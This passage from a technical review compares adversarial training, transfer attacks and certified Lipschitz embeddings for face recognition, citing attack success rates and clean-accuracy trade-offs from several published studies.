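| Training data | Method | Success at 5 levels | Success at 10 levels | LFW accuracy | YTF accuracy |
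|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | Standard | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 95.6% |
| CASIA-WebFace | Adversarial images | 5.7% | 49.5% | 99.4% | 94.7% |
| CASIA-WebFace | MTER | 3.5% | 27.4% | 99.5% | 94.8% |
| VGGFace2 | Standard | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 97.7% |
| VGGFace2 | Adversarial images | 5.5% | 63.8% | 99.5% | 97.2% |
| VGGFace2 | MTER | 6.1% | 35.6% | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| MS-Celeb-1M | Standard | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 97.0% |
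| MS-Celeb-1M | Adversarial images | 20.1% | 62.6% | 99.6% | 96.2% |
| MS-Celeb-1M | MTER | 7.9% | 61.4% | 99.8% | 96.9% |

At 10 levels, MTER is clearly better than fine-tuning on adversarial images for two of the datasets but hardly better for MS-Celeb-1M, the largest. More training data didn't make these models more robust. Zhong and Deng recommend fine-tuning the MS-Celeb-1M model on VGGFace2, which has far fewer people. When they did this, attack success at 10 levels dropped to 19.5%.

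The clean accuracy is hard to reconcile with RobFR's results. Fine-tuning on adversarial images from CASIA-WebFace lowered LFW accuracy by 0.1 points, while RobFR's adversarial training on the same dataset lowered ArcFace's by about 12. Yet the robustness looks similar, since Zhong and Deng's attack succeeded on about half of attempts at 10 levels and RobFR's median for impersonation is 11.42.

This may be partly because Zhong and Deng started from an accurate model and kept clean images in the training, which disturbs the embedding less. But their test was also easier to pass. It used about 12 steps of one level each, no random starting points, and a stricter threshold than RobFR's, which makes impersonation harder. It covered only five targets and did not include dodging attacks.

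Their MNIST results also contain a warning sign. The MTER network misclassified 3.2% of FGSM images but only 1.3% of BIM images, although an iterative attack should do more damage than a single step. The BIM attack had about 80 steps of one level each to cover a perturbation limit of 76 levels, so it may have run out of steps. Masked gradients are another possible explanation. On all the face models, by contrast, the iterative attack did more damage than the single-step attack at 10 levels.

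If the face results held up under C&W and longer attacks with random starts, fine-tuning would make a model robust with far less compute than RobFR's method. Zhong and Deng released their code, so others could test this.

### Attacks that the training left out

A model learns to resist the changes it was trained on, but other changes may still fool it. Before proposing DOA, Wu and colleagues showed this by adversarially training their ten-person VGGFace classifier with pixel budgets of 4 and 8 levels, then attacking it with adversarial glasses.

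The model trained with a budget of 8 did best, but its accuracy still fell below 40% under strong glasses attacks. On unattacked photographs it scored below 70%, about 20 points less than the original model. The classifier had only ten people to tell apart, so a large number of identities can't be the whole reason adversarial training lowers accuracy on unattacked photographs. Training with 50 steps of PGD instead of seven made almost no difference.

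Training with a budget of 16 levels made no progress. Wu and colleagues got around this with a curriculum that starts at 4 levels and repeatedly doubles the budget, up to 32. The resulting models were more accurate on clean photographs but much less robust to the glasses. All of these models did far better against the pixel attacks they had trained on, which suggests that the glasses fooled them because the training and test attacks differed.

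Shapira and colleagues chose the training attack to match a different threat. StyleAT, their 2026 method, fine-tunes existing face models against changes in pose, age or expression. Each batch passes through three branches, and the total loss is a weighted sum:

L = λ₁ · L_clean + λ₂ · L_semantic + λ₃ · L_pixel, with λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ = 1

The clean branch uses unaltered photographs. The semantic branch uses faces edited by a shortened version of the BoundStyle attack, and the pixel branch adds a small ℓ∞ perturbation to those faces. All three branches use a triplet loss, which compares each photograph with another of the same person and with one of the most similar stranger in the batch. The loss penalises the model unless the same-person match is better by a set amount.

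BoundStyle made this practical because it runs about 9.5 times faster than DiffPrivate, the strongest earlier attack of this kind. Shapira and colleagues fine-tuned two convolutional models, a ResNet and a RepVGG, on 52,269 pairs from MS-Celeb-1M. Robust accuracy against BoundStyle rose by up to 28.6%, compared with at most 6.0% for defences designed for other attacks. It rose by up to 46.3% against DiffPrivate, which the models were not trained on. These are the best results from several settings. DiffPrivate works partly through hidden pixel noise, so the pixel branch may explain part of the larger gain.

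StyleAT is newer than RobFR, but it fine-tunes models on a small sample from a large collection to help them resist edited faces, so it doesn't answer the question about data.

### Transfer attacks on robust targets

Attackers without access to a robust model can try images computed on a standard one, and the DPA experiments showed that this can work. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* gives more recent figures for the four models in the threshold table. Its attack generates a new face, so the changes are far larger than any in pixel-based training. The ranges in this table cover five attributes the attacker could choose for the new face.

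| Target | Genuine pairs accepted, FAR 0.1% | Attacks that succeed, FAR 0.1% | Genuine pairs accepted, best accuracy | Attacks that succeed, best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, PGD | 38.9% | 0.5–4.0% | 84.2% | 9.3–39.7% |
| CosFace, PGD | 28.5% | 0.2–1.2% | 84.0% | 6.9–22.4% |
| ArcFace, TRADES | 12.8% | 0.9–12.2% | 59.5% | 47.1–82.6% |
| CosFace, TRADES | 51.9% | 0.4–2.2% | 88.5% | 4.1–19.7% |

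The attack success rates at a FAR of 0.1% are low, but this is only useful if the model still recognises its own users. For one attribute, the TRADES-trained ArcFace model accepts only 12.2% of the attacks, but also only 12.8% of the genuine pairs. At its best LFW threshold, it accepts attacks more often than genuine photographs for that attribute.

The other three models do better. At their best LFW thresholds, they accept 84% to 88% of genuine pairs and at most 40% of the attacks. In the same paper, the attack succeeded 68% to 99% of the time against a standard transformer.

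Some of this resistance probably comes from the models' differences from the attacker's model. When the attacker also used similarity scores from the target, success against all four models fell to zero, although the same scores helped against standard models. The paper suggests that the scores from adversarially trained models are different enough to mislead the attack. An attacker could counter this by preparing the faces on an adversarially trained surrogate, and several can be downloaded from RobFR's library.

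### Certified embeddings

A certificate is a proof that no change below a certain size can alter a decision. In *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition*, Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024) sought one for face verification that holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. They show that a 1-Lipschitz network, whose output never changes by more than its input does, is enough. They then derive the size of change below which the decision can't flip for any given pair of photographs.

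Applied to a typical face recognition system, the method gave only very small guaranteed sizes, and Paik and colleagues had to design a different training method to enlarge them. A little geometry suggests why. The Lipschitz limit applies naturally to the vector v, before the system scales it to length one. To turn v through an angle γ, an attacker has to move its tip by at least ‖v‖ · sin γ. For a 1-Lipschitz network, the change to the image must be at least as large:

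‖x′ − x‖₂ ≥ ‖v‖ · sin |τ − φ|

where φ is the angle between the two embeddings, τ is the threshold, and the gap between them is at most 90 degrees. With a gap of 34 degrees and a v of length 1, this guarantees safety up to a root-mean-square change of 0.74 levels on a 112 by 112 crop. With a v of length 0.1, the figure is 0.07 levels. ArcFace and CosFace place no lower limit on this length. *LipSim* avoids the issue by assuming that the 1-Lipschitz limit holds for the finished embedding of length one.

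For comparison, the median C&W dodging attack needs 0.81 levels against RobFR's standard ArcFace model and 1.86 against the adversarially trained one. To guarantee 1.86 levels across a gap of 34 degrees, a 1-Lipschitz network would need a v of length 2.5. The comparison is unequal because the guarantee covers every possible attack, while the medians come from only one.

The certified model loses less clean accuracy than RobFR's adversarially trained ones. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* reports that it accepts 84.0% of genuine LFW pairs at a FAR of 0.1%. At its best LFW threshold, it accepts 94.8% of genuine pairs and 3.2% of impostor pairs, for an accuracy of 95.8%. The model uses a specially designed 22-layer convolutional backbone and a loss related to CosFace, and was trained on MS1MV3, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M. Its lead over RobFR's models may be due as much to this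 larger dataset as to the method.

Outside the guaranteed range, the certified model is easier to fool. A query attack that estimates gradients from the similarity scores impersonated someone in 25.5% of cases against it, compared with 1.6% to 3.7% against the four adversarially trained models. The average successful change was large, about 8.8 levels if the paper measures pixel values from 0 to 1. The attack with newly generated faces succeeded 76% to 91% of the time when the attacker could use the model's scores. Neither result contradicts the certificate, which covers only small changes to an existing photograph.

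*Lipschitz Thinking* stresses that a certificate proves only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the model accepts two similar-looking strangers as the same person, the certificate guarantees that it will keep making that mistake after any small change to the picture.
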